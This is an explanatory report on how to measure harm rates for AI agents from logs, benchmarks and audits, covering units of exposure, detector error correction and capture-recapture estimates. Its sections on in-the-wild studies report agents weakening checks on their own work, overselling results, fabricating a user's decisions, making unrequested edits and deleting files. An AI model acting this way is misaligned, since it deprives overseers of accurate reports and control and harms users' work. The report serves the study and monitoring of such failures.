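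Insurance claims provide another check, because they don't depend on police reports. In 2024 Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. The driverless cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. People have at least as much reason to claim against a large technology company as against another driver, so underclaiming is unlikely to explain the difference. Waymo does, however, have an interest in the result.

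In June 2025, the federal reporting order changed for driverless cars as well as cars with driver assistance. Operators of driverless cars no longer have to report a crash if it is unlikely to cause more than $1,000 of property damage and meets none of the order's other criteria. If a fleet has 100 crashes a year and 30 are of this kind, its reported count will fall to 70 even if its driving stays the same.

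### Confidential reports from pilots

Some reporting systems are not meant to produce rates. Since 1976 the US space agency NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation. NASA removes names before publishing the reports. The FAA, which can fine pilots or suspend their licences, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person sent NASA a report within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

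These reports are valuable because they explain how mistakes happen. Radar can show that an aircraft flew at the wrong altitude, but only the crew can explain that they misheard a number because two flights had similar call signs. A few candid accounts can justify changing one of the call signs.

NASA warns that the number of reports on a problem doesn't show how common it is. Pilots have a strong reason to report straying from their assigned altitude, because a report protects them against a penalty. They have much less reason to report a confusing sign if they noticed it and avoided a mistake. Several people may also report the same event. Even after duplicates are removed, the total is at best a minimum for the number of events that occurred.

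Reports can also increase because people feel safer making them. The FAA introduced a non-punitive reporting programme for air traffic controllers in 2008. Recorded errors by controllers, mostly cases of aircraft getting too close to each other, rose 53%, from 1,234 in the 2009 fiscal year to 1,887 in 2010. The FAA attributed the rise to better reporting. But the transportation department's inspector general pointed out that errors had also risen 39%, from 353 to 489, at the control centres for high-altitude traffic. Software at these centres had detected such errors automatically for years, so a new willingness to report could not easily explain the increase there. Some of the overall rise was therefore probably real, which would have been very hard to show without the automatic count.

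### From medical charts to agent logs

An AI company could apply the hospital method to its agents' logs. Its triggers might include a restore from backup, a command that reverses an earlier one, or a customer's message that a record is wrong. Software could search every run for these triggers, whereas the Swedish nurses could review only 20 records a month. People outside the team responsible for the agent would then review a random sample of the flagged runs for harm. They should also review some unflagged runs, since hospital triggers miss about one harmful case in seven.

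A purely random sample of agent runs would have to be much larger than a sample of hospital records. The Swedish team found 271 events in 960 records because medical care harms a large share of patients. If an agent does harm once in 1,000 runs, a sample of 960 runs will contain about one harmful run on average and has a 38% chance of containing none.

How often people report agent failures will probably depend on how severe and how visible the failures are. A deleted customer database, like a fall in a hospital ward, is obvious to everyone. Wrong delivery dates in a thousand emails are more like catheter infections, which are common, undramatic and easy to accept as normal.

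A company that stops punishing people for mistakes should also expect more reports at first. Pierdevara and colleagues list fear of disciplinary action among the reasons hospital staff don't report incidents, and the same fear could easily affect an engineer who approved an agent's bad command. Ten of the 34 hospital administrators interviewed for the 2012 study said their reporting data were sometimes hard to interpret, for example because a rise could mean more harm or better reporting. An AI company can often tell which it is by checking whether its automatic triggers have also become more frequent, as long as it hasn't changed them.

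Logs give AI companies a big advantage over hospitals, but they are a poor substitute for medical charts. Because a chart records the patient's condition over time, a reviewer can see a mistake and then the blood test that shows its effect. An agent's log records the agent's own activity and usually ends when the run does. It may show that the agent sent a supplier the wrong payment, but not whether the supplier noticed, complained or missed its own payroll. Even with charts, reviewers need to look beyond a single hospital stay. For a fifth of the harmed patients in the Swedish study, the harm occurred during the stay but was discovered only after discharge.

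Doctors who review charts also share a definition of physical harm and a scale that runs from temporary injury to death. People who review agent logs have no equivalent. One reviewer might count an hour of an engineer's time as harm, while another might count only money that a customer lost permanently, so two careful companies could review identical logs and publish very different rates.

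## Units of exposure and failure rates taken from agents' logs

A company with complete logs knows how much work its agents did as well as what went wrong, so it can calculate a failure rate, whereas a public database provides only a count. But the same harmful events can give rates that differ by a factor of more than 200, depending on whether the company divides them by users or by calls to the model.

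### What to divide by

Santoro calls this the denominator problem and considers AI in healthcare its hardest case. A hospital could divide its adverse outcomes by the number of AI outputs, the number of decisions in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, or the number of patient encounters in which an AI system is active. A single stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, most of which staff never see. If 10 patients are harmed in 1,000 encounters that involve 5,000 AI-assisted decisions and 200,000 outputs, the rate is 1% per encounter, 0.2% per decision and 0.005% per output.

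Santoro argues that each choice of rate implies a different theory of who is responsible. A rate per output focuses on the model, while a rate per decision also includes the clinician who followed or ignored the output. None of the three rates shows that AI caused the harm, because that would require a comparison with patients treated without it. Often the figures don't exist. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes.

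Coding agents leave much better records. Liu, Qiu and colleagues, in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analysed a sample of GitHub Copilot traffic from June 2026 with 3.2 million users, 13 million sessions and 761 million model calls. A model call is one request to the language model, and in this traffic nearly every call came with one use of a tool. Suppose one session in 1,000 did harm, once each, to a different user every time. That makes 13,000 harmful events:

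| Unit | Number in the sample | Harmful events per million |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | 761 million | 17 |
| Session | 13 million | 1,000 |
| User | 3.2 million | About 4,100 |

All three rates are correct, though a vendor would presumably prefer to publish the one at the top. The rate per user also grows with the length of the study, because people accumulate sessions, so it means little without the study period.

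The amount of work in a session also varies. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) covers 121 million calls in 13.9 million sessions, or about nine calls per session, across research, assistant, coding and chat systems. Copilot's sessions averaged nearly 60 calls. An agent with the same risk per call would therefore look more than six times as dangerous per session in the Copilot data.

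What counts as a session can also change suddenly. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of cloud agent sessions on GitHub, contains 54,299 sessions created between 24 November and 8 December 2025. Of these, 35,080 were requests for a code review, which hardly appear in the dataset at any other time. GitHub probably logged review requests as agent sessions for a short period. If agents had failed 54 times in those two weeks, the failure rate would have been 1 per 1,000 sessions with the review requests included and 2.8 without them.

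Tasks are closer to what a customer cares about, but someone has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. Hours are easy to count, but failures per hour are misleading when an agent's speed changes. If an agent does the same work in half the time and makes the same mistakes, its failures per hour double.

Money at stake is a suitable unit of exposure for agents that make payments. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 payments averaging $100 and gets 100 of them wrong, an error rate of 0.1%. If the wrong payments average $5, the errors affect 0.005% of the money. If one of the wrong payments is a $1 million transfer, they affect at least 10%. An insurer would care about the share of money affected, while a supplier waiting for a small payment would care about the error rate.

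It usually makes sense to count the occasions when the harm could have happened. For deleted databases, that means commands run with permission to delete something. Dividing deletions by all tool calls would make an agent look safer if it read a million extra files.

### From one action to a whole run

A rate per action can look tiny even when the risk per run is substantial. If each action has probability p of doing harm, and the actions are independent, the chance that a run of n actions includes at least one harmful action is:

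1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, an agent has a 99.9% chance of getting through one action safely and a 90.5% chance (0.999 to the power of 100) of getting through 100. About 9.5% of 100-action runs therefore cause harm, compared with about 63% of 1,000-action runs.

A harm rate per action can't be converted into a rate per run without knowing how the failures cluster, because actions in the same run are rarely independent. An agent that has mistaken the live database for a test copy, for example, will probably send it several bad commands in a row. Suppose every run has 100 actions, this mistake happens in 1 run in 100, a tenth of the actions in those runs are harmful, and no other run does any harm. The rate is then 0.1% per action, and about 1% of runs do harm. With the same rate per action, the share of harmful runs could be as low as 0.1%, if every action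 in those runs is harmful, or as high as 10%, if no run contains more than one harmful action.

*StateMirror* (2026) examines 4,398 trajectories (full records of agent runs) for "hallucinated" tool calls, which rest on false assumptions about the agent's environment. These calls were strongly clustered. Only 43.9% of trajectories contained any, but affected runs averaged 5.3 if the agent failed its task and 3.1 if it succeeded, or about 2.2 per trajectory across the whole set. If the calls had occurred independently in runs of similar length, about 89% of trajectories would have contained at least one. Estimating the number of affected runs from the average on that assumption would therefore give about twice the actual number.

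Failures also cluster across runs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in successive sessions on the same software project, the chance of a developer objecting to something the agent did was 52% if the previous session included an objection and 34% if it did not. Perhaps the agent kept repeating a mistake, or some projects are harder and some developers more demanding. Either way, a margin of error calculated as if sessions from the same project were independent will be too narrow.

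### Misbehaviour at Meta

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest studies of real traffic. It comes from Meta, where thousands of developers use a coding agent inside their editor. The researchers first categorized the problems in hundreds of trajectories that users had marked with a "dislike". They then had a language model look for the same problems in a random sample of trajectories from five weeks of production use.

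| Category | What the agent does | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | Ignores or only partly follows what the user asked | 15.95% |
| Unrequested changes | Edits things the user didn't ask it to touch | 6.62% |
| Tool call failure | Repeatedly misuses a tool without correcting itself | 14.02% |
| Infinite loop | Repeats the same steps with little or no progress | 5.21% |
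| Any of these | | 29.2% |

The categories add up to more than 29.2% because one trajectory can have several problems. The paper gives the sample size as 42,920 in the text but as "42,807k", or nearly 43 million, in a table caption. The model flagged 12,499 trajectories, which is 29.2% of 42,807 but 29.1% of 42,920. The shares for the separate categories also fit 42,807, so that figure is correct and the "k" must be a slip.

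The 29.2% figure is a rate of misbehaviour, some of it trivial, and up to about a fifth of the flags may be false alarms. In the paper's main example, a user asks for a thorough review with a particular tool, and the agent starts reading the code itself instead. This counts as much as rewriting the wrong files. Because the categories came from complaints, the study can't measure kinds of mistakes that users never noticed.

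Even within Meta, the measured failure rate depends heavily on the unit counted. In a live trial of a system that corrects misbehaving agents, 5.29% of tool calls failed in the group without the system. In a separate trial, the detector checked each run every five steps and flagged a problem in 18.6% of checks when nobody intervened. Both figures are consistent with the 29.2%, because a single failed call doesn't make a trajectory count as a tool call failure if the agent corrects itself, and a long run gets many checks but counts as only one trajectory.

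The choice of category can also change which model looks better. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions in fewer trajectories than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% against 18.7%) but got stuck in loops more often (3.6% against 2.2%).

### Irreversible actions and severe cases

In its study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and judged that 0.8% of them, about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most of those emails were presumably the right ones, so 0.8% measures the opportunity for lasting harm. To get a harm rate, one would multiply it by the share of irreversible actions that were wrong, which Anthropic did not estimate, and add the harm from actions that someone could have reversed but didn't.

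Claude did the scoring, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from checking the underlying records by hand. Claude also could not tell real use from tests, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest-looking calls were security evaluations.

Sampling by tool call also gives long workflows too much weight. Suppose one customer's agent makes 99 harmless edits per job, while another's looks up an address and sends one email. If each does one job, the email is the only irreversible action, so it accounts for 1 of 101 calls but occurs in half of the jobs. Anthropic notes that its sample reflects the volume of agent activity and not necessarily the range of ways people use agents. Nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, where long runs of file edits are common.

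IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that tens of millions of trajectories produced no alerts at the highest severity level and about 1,000 at the moderate level, many of them from deliberate tests.

Public logs allow outsiders to do similar work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from open-source developers who agree to publish them. By September 2026 it had almost 18,000 sessions, with 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls. Users of Claude Code, the most common agent in the collection, interrupted it or pushed back on 50% of prompts. Yet when a language model rated how well each session went, 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50 out of 100. Both figures can be true because the average session has about 13 prompts, so a developer can correct an agent six times and still get working software.

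Tang and colleagues combined 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 from another public source. They counted an episode only when the developer visibly objected, and found 16,118 episodes. About 90% only made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust. Another 8.4% did easily reversible damage to code or systems. Only 11, or about one per 1,900 sessions, did damage that was hard to reverse, for example when an agent deleted work that the developer hadn't saved to the project's history. This rate is rough because the model that assigned severity agreed with human experts in only 64% of test cases. It also excludes damage that developers repaired without comment or never discovered.

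The same study compares agents inside code editors with agents that work from the command line, to which developers tend to delegate broader jobs. Editor agents had 2.6 times as many episodes per developer message as command-line agents. The gap is much smaller per session, because command-line sessions contain more messages. The paper's percentages imply about 0.85 episodes per editor session and 0.68 per command-line session. The order reverses for damage to systems outside the project, with roughly 1.2 cases per 1,000 editor sessions and 4 per 1,000 command-line sessions, so the data can support calling either kind of agent safer, depending on which harm is counted.

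Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) looks for bad conduct whether or not the user objected. Transluce examined 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and its own work. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, it found severe "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens a check on its own work without permission. In 1.8%, it found severe "overselling", in which an agent falsely describes its work as better than it is.

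A case counted as severe if its consequences reached SEV 2 or worse on the kind of scale software companies use, or if the conduct was flagrant. In one session, a faulty tool returned sixteen blank answers to questions meant for the user. The agent made up the answers and filed them as the user's decisions. The user objected, so little damage followed, but the case still counted as severe.

The number of sessions is also a doubtful denominator for monitor evasion, because many sessions have no check for the agent to evade. If a quarter of sessions had such checks, the rate among them would be 7.6%. A single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit rules for code review.

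### Why the rates differ a thousandfold

Put side by side, these figures look irreconcilable:

| Event | Source | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user interrupts or pushes back | Baumann and colleagues | Prompt | 50% |
| The agent misbehaves in one of four ways | Nanda and colleagues | Trajectory | 29.2% |
| A tool call fails | Nanda and colleagues | Tool call | 5.3% |
| The agent severely evades a check | Transluce | Session | 1.9% |
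| The agent does something irreversible, right or wrong | Anthropic | Tool call | 0.8% |
| The agent does damage that is hard to reverse, and the user objects | Tang and colleagues | Session | 0.05% |

Converting every row to the same unit would not make the rates comparable, because each row counts a different event. Tang and colleagues' data show this most clearly. With the same sessions and method, counting all objections gives nearly 1,500 times as many events as counting damage that is hard to reverse.

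The last row and the row on evasion partly cover the same sessions. If Transluce's rate applies to the 5,785 SWE-chat sessions that Tang and colleagues used, about 110 of them contain severe monitor evasion. That is ten times the number of hard-to-reverse episodes in all 20,574 sessions. If an agent switched off a required review and merged working code without the user objecting, Transluce would count the session but Tang and colleagues would not.

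The populations also differ. Meta's developers work with proprietary tools, while SWE-chat's are enthusiasts willing to let strangers read their sessions. No row covers agents that handle payments or medical records in any detail. None of these numbers is suitable as a harm rate for a customer-service agent, though the methods would still apply.

### What a controlled benchmark predicts

In a benchmark, researchers give every agent the same tasks and score them all the same way. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) has 7,400 tasks, most of them from 115 real software projects. The agents had to complete missing code, move or delete files, and run or test functions. The researchers then checked for 11 kinds of misbehaviour. Software detected most kinds by comparing the files before and after each task, and a language model judged the rest from the agent's logs.

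The most striking rate, 98.5%, is for agents that didn't read the right files before acting. It comes from one combination of agent framework and model (Agno with Gemini 2.5 Flash) on tasks that involved running or testing code, and it counts agents that read too many files as well as those that read too few. Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, created files nobody had asked for in 79% of such tasks, but unrequested files such as leftover test scripts rarely hurt anyone. The same agent also deleted files it shouldn't have in 12% of file-management tasks, which is much more worrying.

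The benchmark averages all 11 failure rates, so an extra script counts as much as a deleted file. On tasks that involved running or testing code, Claude Code has a worse average (19%) than GPT-5 in a framework called smolagents (11%). But Claude Code failed to do what it was told in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 11.5% for GPT-5. A company would have to decide which failures matter before using the averages to choose an agent.

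Benchmark rates are good for comparisons because every agent has the same exposure. GPT-5 failed to follow instructions in 11.5% of the running and testing tasks in smolagents, 31.5% in OpenHands and 98% in Agno. The model was the same, so the surrounding framework must account for most of the difference. In ordinary logs, the three frameworks would have had different users and jobs, so nobody could have been sure of the cause. Researchers can also test a remedy quickly with benchmarks. Do and colleagues gave smolagents clearer rules and narrower tools, and its average misbehaviour rate with Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 12.8% to 6.1%.

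A benchmark can't predict harm in use without several more numbers. If 1 in 100 of a company's tasks involves managing files, and backups or reviewers catch 95% of wrong deletions, then a 12% rate of wrong deletions implies lasting damage in 0.12 × 0.01 × 0.05 of its tasks, or 6 per 100,000. If every task involves managing files and the company has no backups or reviewers, the figure is 12,000 per 100,000. The benchmark measures only the 12% rate, and only for models from 2025 that many companies have since replaced.

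Log-based rates already reflect a company's own mix of tasks and some of its safeguards, so they predict next month's failures at that company better than they predict what will happen after it changes the model, gives agents new permissions or stops reading their output. Tang and colleagues make a related point about the low share of serious damage in their data. Nearly all of the problems that were visibly fixed required the developer to push back, so the share applies to an agent with an attentive supervisor, and the same agent could do more harm running unsupervised overnight.

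Technical error rates predict the least. *EmailBench* (2026), which tests agents on office work, found that 99.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's tool calls succeeded (all but 4 of 1,170), but the model passed a much lower share of its tasks. A tool call counts as successful even if it sends a correctly formatted email to the wrong customer.

### Failures per change

Software teams use the change failure rate, which is the share of deployments (releases of new code to a live system) that cause a failure somebody has to repair. Deployments are easy to count, but the number of failures depends on what the team counts as a failure. Suppose that out of 1,000 deployments, engineers reverse 20, urgently patch another 40, and fix small bugs from 90 more the following week. The change failure rate is 2% if only the reversals count, 6% if the urgent patches count too, and 15% if the small bug fixes are also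 included.

Teams can also change the denominator, the number of releases. If a team splits each large release into four small ones and has the same number of failures, its failure rate drops by three-quarters. Agents reduce the effort of making small changes, so this is likely to happen at companies that adopt them, whether or not anyone intends to improve the figures.

The best recent evidence on AI-written code mostly uses substitutes for the change failure rate, and the results depend on the stage at which errors are measured. *Between the Commits* (2026) covers the earliest stage, before code enters a project's history, in a project where Claude wrote all the code. On 15 of 105 occasions (14%), code that Claude generated led to a failed test. Only 4 of the 15 failures came from errors in the program itself, while the others came from mistakes in the tests or tests that Claude had forgotten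 to update. Counting only program errors gives a rate of 3.8%, and a study based on the project's history would miss any error that Claude fixed before the code was added to that history.

At the next stage, developers decide whether to merge a pull request, which is a proposal to change a project's code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examines 33,596 pull requests by agents and counts the unmerged ones as failures. By that measure, the failure rate was 35% for Cursor, 41% for Claude Code, 46% for Devin and 57% for Copilot. But an unmerged change can't break a live system, and strict review raises the measured failure rate while protecting the project's users.

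*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) looks for potential breaking changes, which could stop other software from working with the changed code. Agents introduced them in 3.45% of patches and people in 7.40%. Because a pull request can contain several patches, the shares of pull requests with such a change were higher, at 11.3% for agents and 21.2% for people. Agents had the lower rate by either unit, but they may have had easier jobs, and nobody checked how many of these changes broke anything.

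Data from inside companies are closer to the real change failure rate. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) follows code through a year of reviews and releases. AI-generated changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human ones, but engineers reverted them about 0.9 times as often. Automatic checks and reviewers apparently caught the extra errors, which used up computing time and patience but would not appear in a change failure rate.

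Reversal rates can show the opposite pattern in open-source projects. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reversed changes by the agent OpenHands 34% more often than human changes. The study also measured how often an agent had made the last change to a file before a person fixed a bug in it. For OpenHands, this happened 0.38 times as often as its share of all changes would predict. OpenHands therefore looks worse than people when measured by reversals, but much better when measured by bug fixes. The bug-fix measure leaves out bugs that agents fixed, so it may make agents look better than they are.

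*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review (2026)* shows how a follow-up measure can mislead. At the company it covers, developers opened a bug-fix request within a week of an AI-labelled pull request 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests. They also opened requests for new features 4.8 points more often, which bugs in the earlier code shouldn't cause. The paper estimates the difference between the two effects at 0.3 points, which chance could easily explain. Developers who used AI were doing more of everything, so the extra bug fixes aren't good evidence of faulty code. The researchers call this result suggestive, because they couldn't see whether a fix concerned the same lines of code.

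Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic scanner on code that developers committed to their projects. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines when agents had written more than 99% of the code, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of it. A vulnerability can remain in live code for years before anyone exploits it, so a team that counts only urgent repairs would record these deployments as successes.

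Together, these studies don't show that AI-assisted changes break live systems more often than human ones, but they don't rule out a moderate difference in either direction. Even if the change failure rate falls, the number of failures can rise when there are more deployments. If a company's agents help it go from 1,000 deployments a month to 2,000, and the rate falls from 5% to 4%, its customers will face 80 failures a month, up from 50.

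## Estimating a harm rate when the definition is disputed

A company may know almost everything its agents do but very little about the failures its engineers cause and fix without reporting. Comparing their failure rates then partly measures how closely the company monitors each group. Statistical methods can correct for some of these gaps and bound the error from others, but they all depend on assumptions, and a wrong assumption often can't be detected from the resulting estimate.

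### Comparing agents with people

The ratio that a company observes between an agent's failures and its engineers' failures has two parts:

Observed ratio = true ratio × (agent's capture rate / engineers' capture rate)

Suppose an agent and a team of engineers each make 100,000 changes, 100 of which are harmful. Reviewers find 80 of the agent's harmful changes in a log of all its commands, while the engineers report 40 of theirs. The agent appears to cause harm twice as often, although the two are equally safe. Dividing the observed ratio of 2 by the ratio of the detection rates (80% to 40%) gives the true ratio of 1.

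The correction works only if the company knows both capture rates. If it knows only that it catches 60–90% of the agent's failures and 20–60% of the engineers', the agent's true harm rate could be anywhere from 0.44 to 2 times the engineers'.

When two records cover different events, it is often better to compare only the events that both would contain. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this with police records and the crash reports for driverless cars, or "automated driving systems". It first applies two definitions of a police-reportable crash, one on either side of the disputed threshold. It then compares the types of crash rather than their frequency, because only a few operators have usable mileage figures.

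A software company could count only the outages that its monitoring detects automatically, whoever caused them. This would exclude most small failures, which is a serious drawback if those are the failures agents tend to cause.

### Correcting a detector's mistakes

Many companies use software, often another language model, to search agents' logs for harm. A detector's sensitivity is the share of harmful runs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless runs that it leaves alone. The runs it flags are a mixture of true and false alarms:

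Flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way for language models that grade other models:

True rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 700 of 10,000 runs, or 7%. In a separate hand-labeled sample, it catches 80% of harmful runs and clears 95% of harmless ones. The true rate is then (0.07 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 2.7%. About 267 runs did harm, so most of the 700 flags were false alarms.

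This assumes that the detector makes mistakes at the same rate in the labelled sample as everywhere else. If its specificity on the 10,000 runs is really 94%, the true rate is half as high, at 1.35%. If its specificity is 93%, the true rate is zero. Hand-labelled samples are often too small to distinguish such close specificities. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which evaluates AI-written reviews of scientific papers, estimated its classifier's specificity from 94 examples, and the classifier got three wrong. Allowing for sampling error alone, the real false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%.

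Weak detectors make the problem worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. If a detector flags 20% of harmful runs and 15% of harmless ones, the denominator is the difference, 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the share of runs flagged moves the estimated harm rate by 20 points.

When harm is rare, even an excellent detector's alarms can be mostly false. Suppose an agent does harm once in 100,000 runs, and a detector with 99.9% specificity catches every case. In ten million runs it will flag all 100 harmful ones, along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so 99% of its alarms are false. Correcting for the detector's error rate can still recover the true harm rate in principle. But if the specificity is really 99.89% rather than the assumed 99.9%, the corrected estimate will be 11 harmful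 runs per 100,000, which is 11 times the true rate. Medical screening has the same difficulty. *The First Positive* (2022) calculates that when 1 person in 250,000 has a condition and a test wrongly flags 1 healthy person in 13,000, only about 4.9% of the people flagged have the condition.

The Rogan–Gladen formula also fails when a detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, the agent's automatic quality check flagged no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. With a flagged share of zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number, however poor the detector is.

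The quality check flagged nothing because it could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. A language model in the same system had written notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the check didn't use them. When a check does flag conversations, correcting for its errors can change the estimated defect rate substantially. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a check with 20% sensitivity flags 10% of conversations, the true defect rate is 50% if the check raises no false alarms, or 33% if it wrongly flags one good conversation in 20. They present these figures as a rough illustration because they hadn't measured the check's specificity.

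### When nobody has seen any harm

A company that has seen no harm in n runs can still calculate an upper bound on the harm rate. If each run has probability p of doing harm, the chance of n harmless runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three", for n above 30, to surgeons whose colleagues report operations without complications.

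After 6,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 1 in 2,000. This assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. If the company's detector catches only a share s of harmful runs, the bound becomes:

Upper bound = 3 / (n × s)

With s at 40%, the bound rises to 1 in 800. If s is unknown, there is no bound, and the coffee brand's quality check shows that s can be close to zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly recommends asking, when a drug trial reports no side effects, how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

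The rule also assumes that the observed runs are independent and resemble future runs. Six thousand runs for one careful customer are weak evidence of how an agent will behave for a customer who gives it more permissions.

Readers can't apply the formula to a claim of "0%" that omits the number of runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that 0% doesn't establish a count of zero unless the company also explains how it rounds. Four harmful runs in 1,000 would round to 0% to the nearest percent.

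Under the rule, demonstrating a very low harm rate before release takes a very large number of tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of a regulator that regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, and that starts with even odds on whether the model is safe. The regulator would need at least 915 clean tests if the harm rate in question is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. The paper describes the first number as well within reach of current practice and the second as out of reach. A popular agent may complete 92,000 runs in a morning, so live use can provide the number of runs that testing can't, if somebody checks them for harm.

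According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators tell companies to use the rule of three for side effects that came to light only after a drug went on sale, and advise against calculating frequencies from voluntary reports. However, a small trial gives a high upper bound even for a harmless drug. Similarly, an agent with no harm in 300 runs has an upper bound of 3/300, or 1%, but its actual harm rate may be lower.

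### Two overlapping lists

If a company has two incomplete lists of the same failures, their overlap gives an idea of how many failures are on neither. Ecologists developed the method, called capture–recapture, for counting animals. Suppose engineers have logged 60 harmful actions in a month, customers have complained about 50, and 20 are on both lists. The engineers caught 20 of the 50 that customers noticed, or 40%. If they also caught 40% of all harmful actions, the total is 150:

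Total = (events on list 1 × events on list 2) / events on both lists

The two lists contain 90 different actions, so another 60 escaped both.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change an event's chance of being on the other. Suppose support staff forward 15 complaints to the engineers, who add them to their log. The engineers' list grows to 75 and the overlap to 35, so the estimate drops to 107, although the true number is still 150. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such cases "precaptured" and compare them to fish that a researcher catches, sets aside and counts again in the second sample.

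In the extreme case, one list is a copy of part of the other. MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes its records from the AI Incident Database, so the formula would give a total equal to the size of the database, as if no incidents were missing. The estimate is too high when the lists overlap less than independent lists would, which can happen if engineers fix logged failures before customers notice them.

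*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three lists, because a third lets researchers test whether the first two depend on each other. Even three lists may not settle the total. Jones and colleagues examined three lists of people in England with serious drug problems, drawn from treatment services, probation and arrests for possession. The lists named 192,551 people. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly and gave totals ranging from 288,000 to 927,000. The standard rule for choosing a model selected the one with the highest total, which would have meant that 2.7% of adults under 65 used heroin or crack cocaine, a rate experts considered infeasible.

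The method has been seriously tested on agents once. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system and shut down the software that delivered two of the logs, so that both lost some of the actions. A separate counter recorded the true total, which ranged from 316 to 353 actions per run. When the estimate used only those two logs, its 95% interval contained the true total in 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low. The same outages had damaged both logs, so many of the actions missing from one were also missing from the other.

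Theodoro then added a different kind of record, the state of the data after the agent had finished. The interval now contained the true total in 269 of the 277 runs. The study excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting them all as misses would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%. These results are good, but they come from one test system and cover all actions, not just harmful ones.

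The estimate can also fail without any sign in the output. In simulations, Theodoro made the logs a fifth more likely to lose actions that the final data didn't show. The interval then contained the true value only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before.

A company should therefore choose lists of failures that were found in different ways, such as refund records and backup restorations, rather than engineers' tickets and reports based on those tickets.

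### Counting contested cases both ways

Sometimes everyone agrees on what happened but not on whether it counts. More data won't settle such a dispute, but an analyst can report the rate under both answers:

Lowest rate = clear cases / exposure

Highest rate = (clear cases + contested cases) / exposure

If an agent has 12 clear failures and 18 contested ones in 10,000 runs, its failure rate is between 1.2 per 1,000, counting only the clear failures, and 3 per 1,000, counting both. *The Agent Incident Registry* used the same method to estimate that 27–42% of agents' recorded actions did real harm.

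Two agents' ranges can overlap even when one is clearly safer. Suppose a second agent has 20 clear failures and 15 contested ones in the same number of runs, for a range of 2 to 3.5 per 1,000. If every contested case depends on the same question, such as whether a person's approval excuses the agent, the answer must be the same for both agents. The second agent is then worse whether the contested cases are excluded (20 failures to 12) or included (35 to 30). If the contested cases raise unrelated questions, it remains uncertain which agent is safer.

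The range covers only recorded events and only disputes the analyst acknowledges. An overconfident analyst who marks nothing as contested will get a very narrow range. Mengesha and colleagues decline to give an estimate if experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. That seems sensible, since few decisions would be the same at 1 harm per million runs as at 100 per million.

### Random audits

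A random audit of agents' runs, like a hospital's review of patient records, doesn't depend on anyone having reported a failure. If auditors sample flagged and unflagged runs separately, they can add the two results together:

Harmful runs = flagged runs × harmful share of flagged sample + unflagged runs × harmful share of unflagged sample

Suppose a detector flags 10,000 of a million runs. Auditors read 500 of these and find harm in 100, which implies 2,000 harmful runs. They also read 2,000 of the 990,000 unflagged runs and find harm in two, which implies another 990. The total is about 3,000 per million. About a third of that total comes from two audited runs, so chance alone could put the number of harmful unflagged runs anywhere from about 120 to 3,600. Reading more unflagged runs would improve the estimate far more than reading more flagged ones.

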